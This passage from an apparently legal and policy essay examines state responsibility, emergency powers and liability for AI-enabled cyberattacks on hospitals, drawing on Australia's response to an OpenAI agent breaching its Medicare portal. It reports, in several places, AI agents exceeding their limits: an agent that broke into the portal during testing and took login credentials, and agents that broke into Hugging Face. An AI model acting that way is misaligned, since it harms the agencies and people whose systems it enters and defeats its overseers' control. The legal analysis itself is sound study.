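An Australian parliamentary committee had been studying AI since August. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only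 if they give security agencies early access to them. The first proposal would address the weakness of deadlines that start only when a company reports an incident internally, but Australia cannot impose it in the United States, where most of the leading companies' laboratories are.

The government ran its own rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It did not publish the report, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, as part of a bill due in parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently notify at their own discretion.

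The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. They ask officials to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they create no duty and set no start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes another recommendation, to explore legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. This protection would be modelled on an existing Australian rule that limits how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. Such protection encourages companies to report early, but may also make their admissions harder to use against them later. A sensible law would protect prompt reports without excusing the conduct they describe.

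The review also suggested a criminal offence of failure to prevent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply where a company's model "engages in harmful conduct" that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This wording fits a runaway agent well. It is less clear that a model "engages in" an attack that a criminal customer directs, so the drafters would have to say whether the offence covers misuse.

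Australia's federal police said that they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action. So no Australian court has considered whether, under present law, a company commits an offence when its AI agent breaks into a system without anyone intending it to.

*Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Australia's existing national crisis management framework as the overall guide for major AI incidents. The framework gives ministers a structure once they know of a crisis, but in September the warning took seven days to reach the responsible minister's office and nine to reach the prime minister's.

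### Switching everyone off

A developer's home state can intervene abruptly. In June 2026, the United States ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models for all users for 18 days.

Shutting the model off prevented its misuse while it was off, but also showed how badly the available tools fit the job. The order classified users by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is misusing a model, so it covered a German hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Anthropic's systems also could not carry out the order as written.

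If E's hospitals had been using Mythos 5 to find their own weaknesses, they would have lost access through no fault of their own and had little legal recourse against Washington. International law gives no state a general right to keep receiving a foreign company's services, although a trade agreement might help in some cases. Biometric Update observes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how the restriction could be reviewed.

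Governments need an emergency power of this kind, because waiting for proof may be too dangerous when a safeguard has failed for every user at once. But the response could be much narrower without being any slower in the first few hours. Developers could prepare to disable only the capability in question, such as advanced hacking, or to keep access open for defenders they had already vetted. The government could publish a time limit, tell other governments what the danger was, and let an independent body examine the secret evidence before extending the order.

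The order also did not affect copies outside Anthropic's control. If thieves had already taken the weights, they could have kept using the model after customers, including defenders, lost access.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most powerful AI industries, have promised each other a way to talk in an emergency. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" after the two countries' September summit. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI.) The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

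The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the US-China channel. The answers determine what the channel can be used for.

If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent during a test and the agent broke into an American power company, the Chinese government could call to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, thinks the two governments currently have no clear way of giving each other that assurance. The caller could be lying, so the assurance would be much more credible if the company's logs came with it.

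If "incident" means any intrusion that uses AI, the channel would also cover deliberate misuse, including operations like GTG-1002. But the government receiving the call might be running the operation itself, and neither side will readily discuss its own spies. A workable definition might begin with accidents and attacks by private actors. The rules might also require each government to say quickly whether an operation is its own, without having to reveal lawful secrets, and even a refusal to answer would give the caller some information.

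Some dangerous events involve no intrusion. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* recounts a CNN report from September that American forces prepared to intercept a ship because an AI-generated intelligence assessment wrongly indicated that it was carrying Chinese nuclear weapon components. Officials found the mistake in time. If the report is accurate, a call to Beijing might have been useful, but a definition limited to cyberattacks would exclude the case.

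Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *Доналд Тръмп*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Press reports from Shenzhen do not define an incident or name any contacts, and neither government appears to have published these details. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American chip curbs among the strains on the relationship. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

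For now, therefore, the channel is a political promise, and most of its content is undecided. It is also bilateral, so if a developer in either country discovered that a customer was attacking E, the agreement as announced would not require anyone to tell E.

### What can the injured state do itself?

E can start by asking the developer directly for help, which is probably fastest, and asking the governments of D and B at the same time. Under the UN's voluntary norms of 2015, states should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to reduce harmful activity coming from their territory. A good request would include the time of the attack, the network addresses involved and a sample of the evidence, so that the recipient could act without first opening an inquiry.

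A request also has a legal effect, even though nobody has to grant it. Once D and B have received a credible warning, they can no longer claim ignorance. If the disputed duty of due diligence binds them, they may breach it by failing to take reasonable measures.

E needs no special justification to protect its own networks by disconnecting machines or blocking traffic from the compute provider. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call *retorsion*, such as expelling a diplomat. These measures are all legal, but they may not stop an attacker who is already inside its networks.

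Suppose E's own specialists could disable the rented machine in B from a distance. Many states would regard this as a violation of B's sovereignty unless B had agreed. (The United Kingdom doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, so on its view some limited operations would need no excuse.) E might then defend the operation as a *countermeasure*, an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take to make another state stop breaking the law or make amends. The Articles on State Responsibility attach conditions:

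- B itself must have committed a wrongful act. If B neither carried out the attack nor failed in a duty to stop it, E cannot take countermeasures against B, however guilty the customer is.
- E must first call on B to comply. It must normally also give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, but it can skip those two steps if urgent action is necessary to preserve its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury, and as far as possible E must be able to reverse it. E may not use force or violate fundamental human rights.
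- E must stop when B complies.

The first condition causes the most trouble. The United States and Britain hold that due diligence in cyberspace isn't a binding duty. On that view, a state that merely fails to stop a private attacker has breached no such duty, so E would have nothing to counter. If E misjudges who was responsible, its own act is unlawful, even if the mistake was honest. The Medicare case would have failed on this ground. The Lowy Institute notes that nobody suggests the US government ordered the intrusion, and nothing public indicates that it knew about it at the time.

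E could in principle take countermeasures against D if D knew that its developer's model was in use and refused to act. E could suspend an obligation it owes D, for instance under a customs or tax treaty. That would put pressure on D's government over weeks or months, which is too slow to help patients tonight.

The *plea of necessity* does not require that anyone has broken the law, so E can use it even if it doesn't know who the attacker is. Germany and the Netherlands have both accepted that the plea can apply to cyber operations. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community. E also can't rely on the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger. Out-of-date software in the hospitals probably wouldn't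 count as a substantial contribution.

The International Law Commission illustrates the plea of necessity with the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to limit the spill failed, Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its territorial waters, to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that ecological necessity justified abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. The court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest but found that the dangers Hungary described were uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

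Failing ventilators would meet the test of imminent peril much more easily than a slow threat to groundwater. The main obstacle would then be the "only way" requirement. If the developer would close the account within ten minutes of a telephone call, E cannot plead necessity for breaking into the server, even if doing so would be quicker. The plea is much stronger if nobody answers, or if the attackers are running an open-weight model on a machine whose provider ignores E's messages. A reliable contact point in B would therefore help E and also protect B from intervention.

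E must also know what else is running on the machine, because other customers may share it. If one of them is a hospital in B, shutting down that hospital to save one in E would impair B's essential interests, and the plea would fail. A successful plea excuses the breach, but the Articles expressly leave open whether E must compensate those it harmed.

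## Who must repair the damage, and how is the cost divided?

After the attackers lose their access, country E still has to get its hospitals working again. It must start the repairs within hours, with whatever help it can get. A dispute over who pays can last for years, and E may end up bearing the whole cost.

### Getting the hospitals working again

Repairs can take months even when they go well. In May 2021 a criminal gang encrypted much of the Irish health service's computer network. The gang handed over the decryption key within a week without being paid a ransom, but the service needed until September to restore almost all its systems. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled appointments, and Irish taxpayers bore the cost.

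E's technicians would do most of the restoring, because they know the hospitals' systems. They need clean backups and must check that the attackers left no hidden way back in. Meanwhile, doctors must treat the patients whose care the attack interrupted. If the attackers got in through a flaw in commercial software, usually only its maker can repair it properly. If they also got around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer in D has to close that gap, or somebody else will use it against another country.

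The technicians also depend on whoever holds the records of the intrusion. When OpenAI notified Services Australia of the Medicare breach by email, it said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, according to Information Age. But Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the agent took login credentials. The two accounts may refer to different things, but an agency that relied on the email alone might have left stolen passwords in use. Services Australia checked OpenAI's account against its own logs. It also formed a team to fix the portal's code and began looking at ways to retire the portal.

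Foreign help is mostly voluntary. The strongest duty concerns chemical attacks. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to contribute to assistance for victims, for instance by paying into a fund or declaring in advance what it could send. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, parties must support a member state if the Security Council decides that a breach of the convention has endangered it. This duty fits an attack by another state better than one by a private group. No worldwide treaty creates a similar duty for cyberattacks. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 created a reserve of private incident-response firms, but only member states and some associated countries can call on it.

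### What a state owes for breaking the law

If E can show that another state broke international law, the Articles on State Responsibility require that state to end the breach and make full reparation for the injury it caused. Reparation can take three forms, which a court can combine.

*Restitution* restores the situation before the breach, for example by returning stolen data. A state does not owe it if restoration is impossible or the burden would far outweigh the benefit. *Compensation* covers financial damage, such as rebuilding computer systems, medical treatment and lost income. *Satisfaction* covers non-financial injury, such as the affront to a state, and usually consists of an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology.

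Full reparation covers only the injury that the breach caused. Suppose the attackers do $7 billion of damage before E's warning reaches host state B, and another $3 billion while B ignores it. If B's only breach was ignoring the warning, it owes at most $3 billion. E would also have to show that B could have stopped the later damage. Bosnia's claim for compensation over Srebrenica failed on this point.

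In 2022, the International Court of Justice eased the Democratic Republic of the Congo's burden of proof against Uganda, which had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed to restrain rebel groups there. The court required Uganda to prove that a given injury in Ituri did not result from that failure. But the court relied on the occupation, and B's control over a commercial data centre is much weaker than an army's control over a district. The Congo had asked for more than $11 billion and received $325 million, partly because its evidence of the losses was poor. E should therefore start documenting its losses on the first day. A court could also reduce the award if E's hospitals had negligently left known flaws unfixed.

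### Payment when nobody broke a rule

D may have taken every reasonable precaution and still be the home of the model that criminals used. In that case, D has broken no duty of due diligence and owes no reparation. The International Law Commission addressed this situation for dangerous industries in its 2006 principles on the allocation of loss, which aim to get victims "prompt and adequate compensation". They ask the state where the activity takes place to:

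1. make the operator of the activity, or another suitable person, liable without proof of fault;
2. require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security;
3. set up an industry-wide fund where appropriate;
4. find additional money if all this is not enough;
5. give foreign victims access to its courts on terms no worse than those its own people enjoy.

The covered losses include the cost of reasonable emergency measures, so E could ask for its technicians' overtime as well as for destroyed equipment.

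The principles are recommendations. Like the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, they cover only harm from physical consequences, so they probably don't apply directly to AI misuse. They also define the operator as the person in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. A factory's operator is easy to identify, but an attack that uses a hosted model on rented chips has at least three possible operators: the developer, the compute provider and the criminal.

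The fifth measure would be the easiest to adopt, because D's parliament could open its courts to E's hospitals without waiting for a treaty or deciding who the operator is.

### What OpenAI offered Australia

OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach is the best recent example of a developer trying to make amends to a foreign state. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI promised a taskforce with independent Australian members, technical assistance, and credits from its Daybreak for Frontline Defenders fund. Stanciuc adds that the taskforce was due by the end of the year to propose better rules for reporting such incidents.

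The fund is nominally worth $1 billion. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) explains that the money comes as subsidised access to models, training, technical support and partnerships. Australia would therefore receive services, and OpenAI has announced neither Australia's share nor any cash payment. Subsidised access is useful to an agency that needs to find its own weaknesses, but it also brings OpenAI new users, so its value to Australia may be less than its list price.

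Jason Kwon of OpenAI apologised to the Australian parliamentary committee in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

International law did not require OpenAI to do any of this. An apology resembles the legal remedy of satisfaction, and Kwon's promises resemble the assurances of non-repetition that a state sometimes owes after a breach. But these are duties of states, and Australia has not accused the United States of any breach.

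Australian law is less clear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", but no court has ruled on this. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing Australia's public broadcaster, reports that the government asked a taskforce in September to check whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, and that government sources thought a violation unlikely. The experts in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Australia might instead have sued for its costs, but there is no public sign that it did. On present evidence, the whole package was voluntary.

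Australia would also have trouble working out how much to claim. Stone asked officials how much staff time the response had taken, whether the government had needed outside help and what other work had been delayed, and nobody could tell him. The new law may not require compensation. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies, including security controls, rapid notice and independent evaluation. None is a duty to compensate victims, and fines normally go to the treasury rather than to them.

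### Satellites and reactors

States have agreed in advance to pay for accidents in a few dangerous fields. The simplest agreement, the 1972 Space Liability Convention, makes a launching state liable for damage that its space object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless, and sets no upper limit on the amount. A launching state is any state that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If there are several, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can recover part of it from the others.

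In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and cleanup and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 it accepted C$3 million, about a fifth of its costs, even though nobody disputed whose satellite it was. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. The case is still a helpful precedent for a government that has to search its networks after an intrusion, because most of Canada's claim was for finding and removing debris.

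The main treaties on nuclear accidents put all liability on the operator of the reactor, a rule called *channelling*. Victims don't have to work out whether the designer, the builder or a parts supplier was at fault, and they bring their claims in one country's courts. The operator must carry insurance, and in exchange the treaties let states cap its liability. Public money covers some of the damage above the cap.

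| Regime | Who pays first | Must the victim prove fault? | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention | Launching states | Not for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight | No cap |
| Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions, as amended from 2022 | Reactor operator | No | At least €700 million from the operator; public funds raise the total to €1.5 billion |
| US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 | The operator's insurer, then all reactor operators together | Not for a major accident | About $16 billion |

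The European public money comes in two layers. The state where the reactor stands covers compensation up to a total of €1.2 billion, and all member states together supply the last €300 million. Another treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, bases countries' contributions mainly on their nuclear generating capacity. An AI fund could similarly set higher contributions for countries with more AI chips.

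The nuclear liability treaties are especially relevant to misuse because they excuse the operator if war or insurrection causes the accident, but not if terrorists do. The operator has to pay the victims and can then try to recover the money from the terrorists. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a weaker version of this rule, under which nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should remain responsible for downstream harm even when others misuse their systems.

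That conclusion is most convincing when a thief steals a model's weights from a poorly guarded server, because that closely resembles an intruder entering a power station. It is less convincing when an ordinary customer deceives a hosted model, since the developer must serve millions of strangers to do business. An open-weight developer has no site to guard after publication, so the question is whether it should have published the weights.

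Chernobyl's victims outside the Soviet Union got no compensation under the nuclear liability treaties, because the Soviet Union had joined neither of the two main conventions that existed in 1986. Several European governments reserved the right to claim compensation, but none pursued a claim, and no state received any. The general law was uncertain, and governments with reactors of their own had reason not to create a precedent. Britain paid its own hill farmers for sheep they could not sell. If only careful countries join a liability treaty, victims of accidents caused by other countries have no claim under it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers.

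### Negligence claims and the limits of insurance

Without a treaty, E's hospitals would have to sue a company under national law. In the United States, they would usually need to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already matter in such cases. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a developer might be negligent for ignoring a well-known safety framework, even if its competitors ignored it too.

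That would establish carelessness, but the hospitals would still have to prove that it caused their losses, and the developer would argue that a criminal's deliberate act caused them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more favourable to claimants on this point. It treats software as a product, requires no proof of fault, and does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party's act contributed to the damage. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But claimants must show that the product was defective, and only individuals can claim, so an injured patient might have a case while the hospitals would need another legal basis.

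*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explores what a cross-border system could look like by comparing vaccine injury schemes, nuclear liability, financial rescues and environmental law. It identifies principles that might be relevant to AI, including strict liability, channelling, compensation funds and other ways of pooling risk, and examines what limits their use. It does not propose an institution, because the political and economic obstacles to a binding agreement are so great.

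Tran's account is most useful on where private insurance stops working. Insurers do well when they can identify the victims, measure the harm and settle quickly, and some already cover losses from chatbots' mistakes. For a nuclear accident, the state often has to act as insurer of last resort. Attacks on critical infrastructure are a harder case because the harm spreads through many systems at once and governments may act alone for security reasons. Victims in countries with weak insurance markets would also get less compensation.

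Past disasters support this caution. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant to hold ¥120 billion of cover, about 1% of the compensation, which has passed ¥10 trillion. The United States government put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion, and the drug company Merck spent years arguing with its insurers over whether its $1.4 billion loss fell under a war exclusion. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. E's hospitals could therefore lose their cover in a severe attack if somebody linked the attackers to a government.

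Insurance can still pay for smaller losses, and an insurer that checks a developer's security before setting the premium gives the developer a reason to improve it. When losses exceed what insurers can carry, victims will go unpaid unless public money covers the rest. Tran fairly objects that taxpayers would then be underwriting a private technology that, unlike vaccination, is not clearly a public good. A levy on developers and compute providers would partly answer this objection.

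### When several states contributed

International law normally judges each state by its own conduct and its own obligations. If B ignored a warning and D had no law on dangerous models, each is responsible for its own failure. The rule on aid or assistance would add further responsibility only if the attackers were acting for another state, for example if they were A's soldiers and B had knowingly given them computing time.

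This leaves open how much each state must pay. In *Corfu Channel*, the court ordered Albania to pay Britain's full claim of £843,947, although the evidence suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines. In the Congo's case against Uganda, the court said that one contributor must sometimes repair all the damage, and that in other situations a court should divide the cost among the contributors. It gave no clear test for choosing between them.

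In 2020 a group of scholars led by André Nollkaemper proposed the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, which cover *indivisible injury*, meaning harm that cannot be divided according to what each contributor caused. Every state that contributed to such an injury through a wrongful act must in principle make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. A state that has paid can then seek contributions from the others. E could claim full reparation from the state with the most money or the most accessible courts, and the contributors would have to settle their shares among themselves.

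The rule is fair to victims, but its drafters acknowledge that it goes beyond settled law in places. It also covers only states and international organisations, whereas most parties to an AI attack are private.

### Which contributor should pay more?

People who want to divide the cost use at least five criteria, and these give different answers.

The criterion of *control* favours charging whoever could have stopped the attack. That is the developer for a hosted model and the compute provider for an open-weight model run on rented chips. Used alone, this criterion would reward a developer for giving up control, because publishing the weights would end its liability. Any test based on control therefore has to take into account the decision to publish the weights.

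Under *causation*, those whose conduct made a difference to the damage pay for it. This limit is necessary because it would be absurd to charge a company whose product played no part. But the principle covers too many people, down to the maker of the chips, and it fails where the criminals could easily have used another model, because the company's conduct then made little difference.

*Knowledge* increases the share of the cost borne by anyone who received a warning. This matches most people's sense of blame, but it gives companies a reason not to investigate. The usual remedy is to also count what a careful company would have known.

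*Capacity* means charging those who can afford to pay or could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Victims are compensated, but a rich company that took every precaution may feel that it is paying for somebody else's crime. *Benefit* is a better reason for charging that company, because a firm that profits from a risky product should bear the resulting losses and can spread them across its customers through prices. E's hospitals may also benefit from the model, but presumably much less than its developer.

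A workable division would use control and knowledge to decide who was at fault. At a separate stage, it would use benefit and capacity, which are poor tests of fault, to decide who pays into a fund. Causation would limit responsibility at both stages.

### Ten billion dollars and five states

Suppose a criminal in country A rents chips in B from a company based in C, runs a model made in D and does $10 billion of damage in E. Investigators find that the provider in C skipped its own identity checks, that the developer in D released the model despite a known gap in its safeguards, and that B's police ignored E's first warning. Some of E's hospitals had not fixed an old flaw. The states of A, C and D had reasonable laws and enforced them.

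An imaginary court with jurisdiction over all the parties assigns 50% of the fault to the user, 20% to the developer, 15% to the provider, 5% to state B and 10% to E's hospitals. The user has only $10 million.

Under *fault-based shares*, each party pays only its own percentage. E collects $2 billion from the developer, $1.5 billion from the provider, $500 million from B and $10 million from the user. It must absorb its own $1 billion share and the $4.99 billion that the user can't pay.

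Under *joint liability with recourse*, E can collect from any one of the other parties at fault the full $9 billion for which they are together responsible. It would probably choose the developer. The developer then recovers what it can from the rest, and a legal rule must determine who bears the user's unpaid $4.99 billion. If the developer bears all of it, it pays $6.99 billion in the end. The table instead shows the result if the developer, the provider and B split the unpaid amount in proportion to their fault.

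Under *capped operator liability with a public fund*, the developer counts as the operator and pays the first $1 billion whether or not it was careless. State D adds $1 billion, and a fund of participating states adds $2 billion. The developer can recover the user's $10 million. These amounts are invented and are more generous than the European nuclear limits.

| Who bears the loss (in $ billion) | Fault-based shares | Joint liability with recourse | Capped liability with a public fund |
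|---|---|---|---|
| User in A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| State B | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0, apart from payments into the fund |
| Compute provider from C | 1.50 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Developer in D | 2.00 | 4.50 | 0.99 |
| State D | 0 | 0 | 1.00, plus payments into the fund |
| International fund | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| E and its people | 5.99 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The first two columns depend on E proving that somebody other than the user was at fault. If E can prove this, joint liability looks much the best for it, and the capped scheme looks no better than fault-based shares. If the developer, the provider and B all took reasonable care, and E's hospitals did too, E would receive $10 million under either joint liability or fault-based shares. The capped scheme would still pay $4 billion, and probably much sooner, because nobody would have to argue about fault first.

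The cap also gives a developer little financial reason to prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, because the developer can never lose more than $1 billion. Channelling protects the provider and B, so they pay nothing for their carelessness. A better version would remove the cap for a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model, and let the fund recover money from a provider or a state that ignored a warning. This would bring back some of the litigation the scheme was meant to avoid, but E would already have its $4 billion while the others argued.

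Open-weight models also need a different rule for channelling liability. If developers had to insure against every later use of these models, few would release them, even when the danger was small. Charging compute providers instead would miss criminals who use their own chips. A levy on large purchases of AI chips would cover nearly all AI computing, but hospitals and universities that do no harm would also have to pay it.

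No existing law would apply any of these three systems to the whole case. E would have to bring separate claims against companies in the courts of C and D, or in its own courts if it could later enforce the judgments abroad. A claim against B would require an international tribunal whose jurisdiction B had accepted, and E would have to win on the disputed duty of due diligence.

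## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments could settle the dispute over due diligence by agreeing on what they owe one another. They have adopted several texts on AI since 2023, but only one is a treaty, and it was not yet in force in autumn 2026. How much these texts help country E depends on who has a duty, whether that duty applies before, during or after an attack, whether it is binding, and who checks compliance.

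The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentional or not. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but assigned no specific tasks. Companies made their own commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That September, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI.

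The early agreement did not last. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that American Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit against regulation that could hold back the technology.

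### A treaty with one ratification

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. As of October 2026, only the EU had ratified it.

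According to LexBlog, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and then a three-month wait before it enters into force. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. None of the EU's own members has signed separately, so unless more countries sign, the three must come from the 15 Council members that have, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If the last ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

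Signing already has a small legal effect. In Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the lawyer Mujib Jimoh points out that signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. He calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far mainly signals what governments support.

If D, the home state of an AI developer, became a party, it would have to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These would include testing systems before their first use "where appropriate". D would also have to ensure accountability for harm and exchange relevant information with the other parties. These mostly preventive obligations would give D a binding duty to regulate that doesn't depend on the disputed rules for cyberspace.

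The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the chapters, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act, and only to companies that market or use AI in the EU, so the convention will add little to what European law already requires of developers.

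Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty's exemptions for most private activity to limit its effect, and The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the arrangement a "get-out clause". "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because a party that did nothing about private AI would be in breach. But a party that relied on company pledges could claim that these were appropriate measures, and E would struggle to prove otherwise.

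The convention also excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. A party could still regulate a model that ordinary criminals might use, but the convention would leave out most of what intelligence services do with AI. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal shows why that exception is needed.

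The convention offers E's patients little help in getting compensation. Parties must provide remedies for human rights violations, but only as far as their existing international obligations require. E's patients would therefore still have to show that D's human rights duties extend to people outside its territory.

A Conference of the Parties would oversee the treaty. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference could make recommendations and help settle disputes, but could not impose penalties. Even so, according to Portfolio, some governments may hesitate to ratify because the conference could gradually create shared expectations that limit their freedom to regulate.

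### Company reports and shared tests

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under its reporting framework, companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers but does not audit them.

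On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital ministers, including the American one, endorsed a revised version of the framework. They acknowledged that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also reported "significantly broader private sector engagement" but did not say how many companies had submitted reports.

Asking companies the same questions makes it easier to notice what one of them has left out. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may well cover false answers. But a company with poor safeguards can still meet the framework's requirements by describing them honestly, or it can decide not to report at all.

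Government AI testing institutes cooperate through a network launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work fairly well. The members, which do not include China, run the same tests on the same models and compare their methods, because differences in a test's set-up can change the result.

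This is useful preparation for enforcing a rule, because if testers in D and E got different results from the same model, each government could dismiss the other's findings. The G7 ministers also planned talks with network members on making risk assessments comparable. But membership doesn't oblige an institute to test a particular model or to warn a country at risk from it, and the network can't delay a release.

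### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate argued that the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

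The panel reviews evidence and does not make rules. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that in September the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its first report found, in UN secretary-general António Guterres's words, that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities" (Radio Generation, *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). Such a report could help E show that D should have foreseen a danger, but the panel can't make a company hand over its logs.

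The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political counterpart, is open to every UN member and first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Their inclusion is the best argument for the Dialogue, since one of them may well suffer the first serious attack. The Dialogue gives them a chance to be heard, but it imposes no duties on D or on B, the host state.

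### The Paris Call, clause by clause

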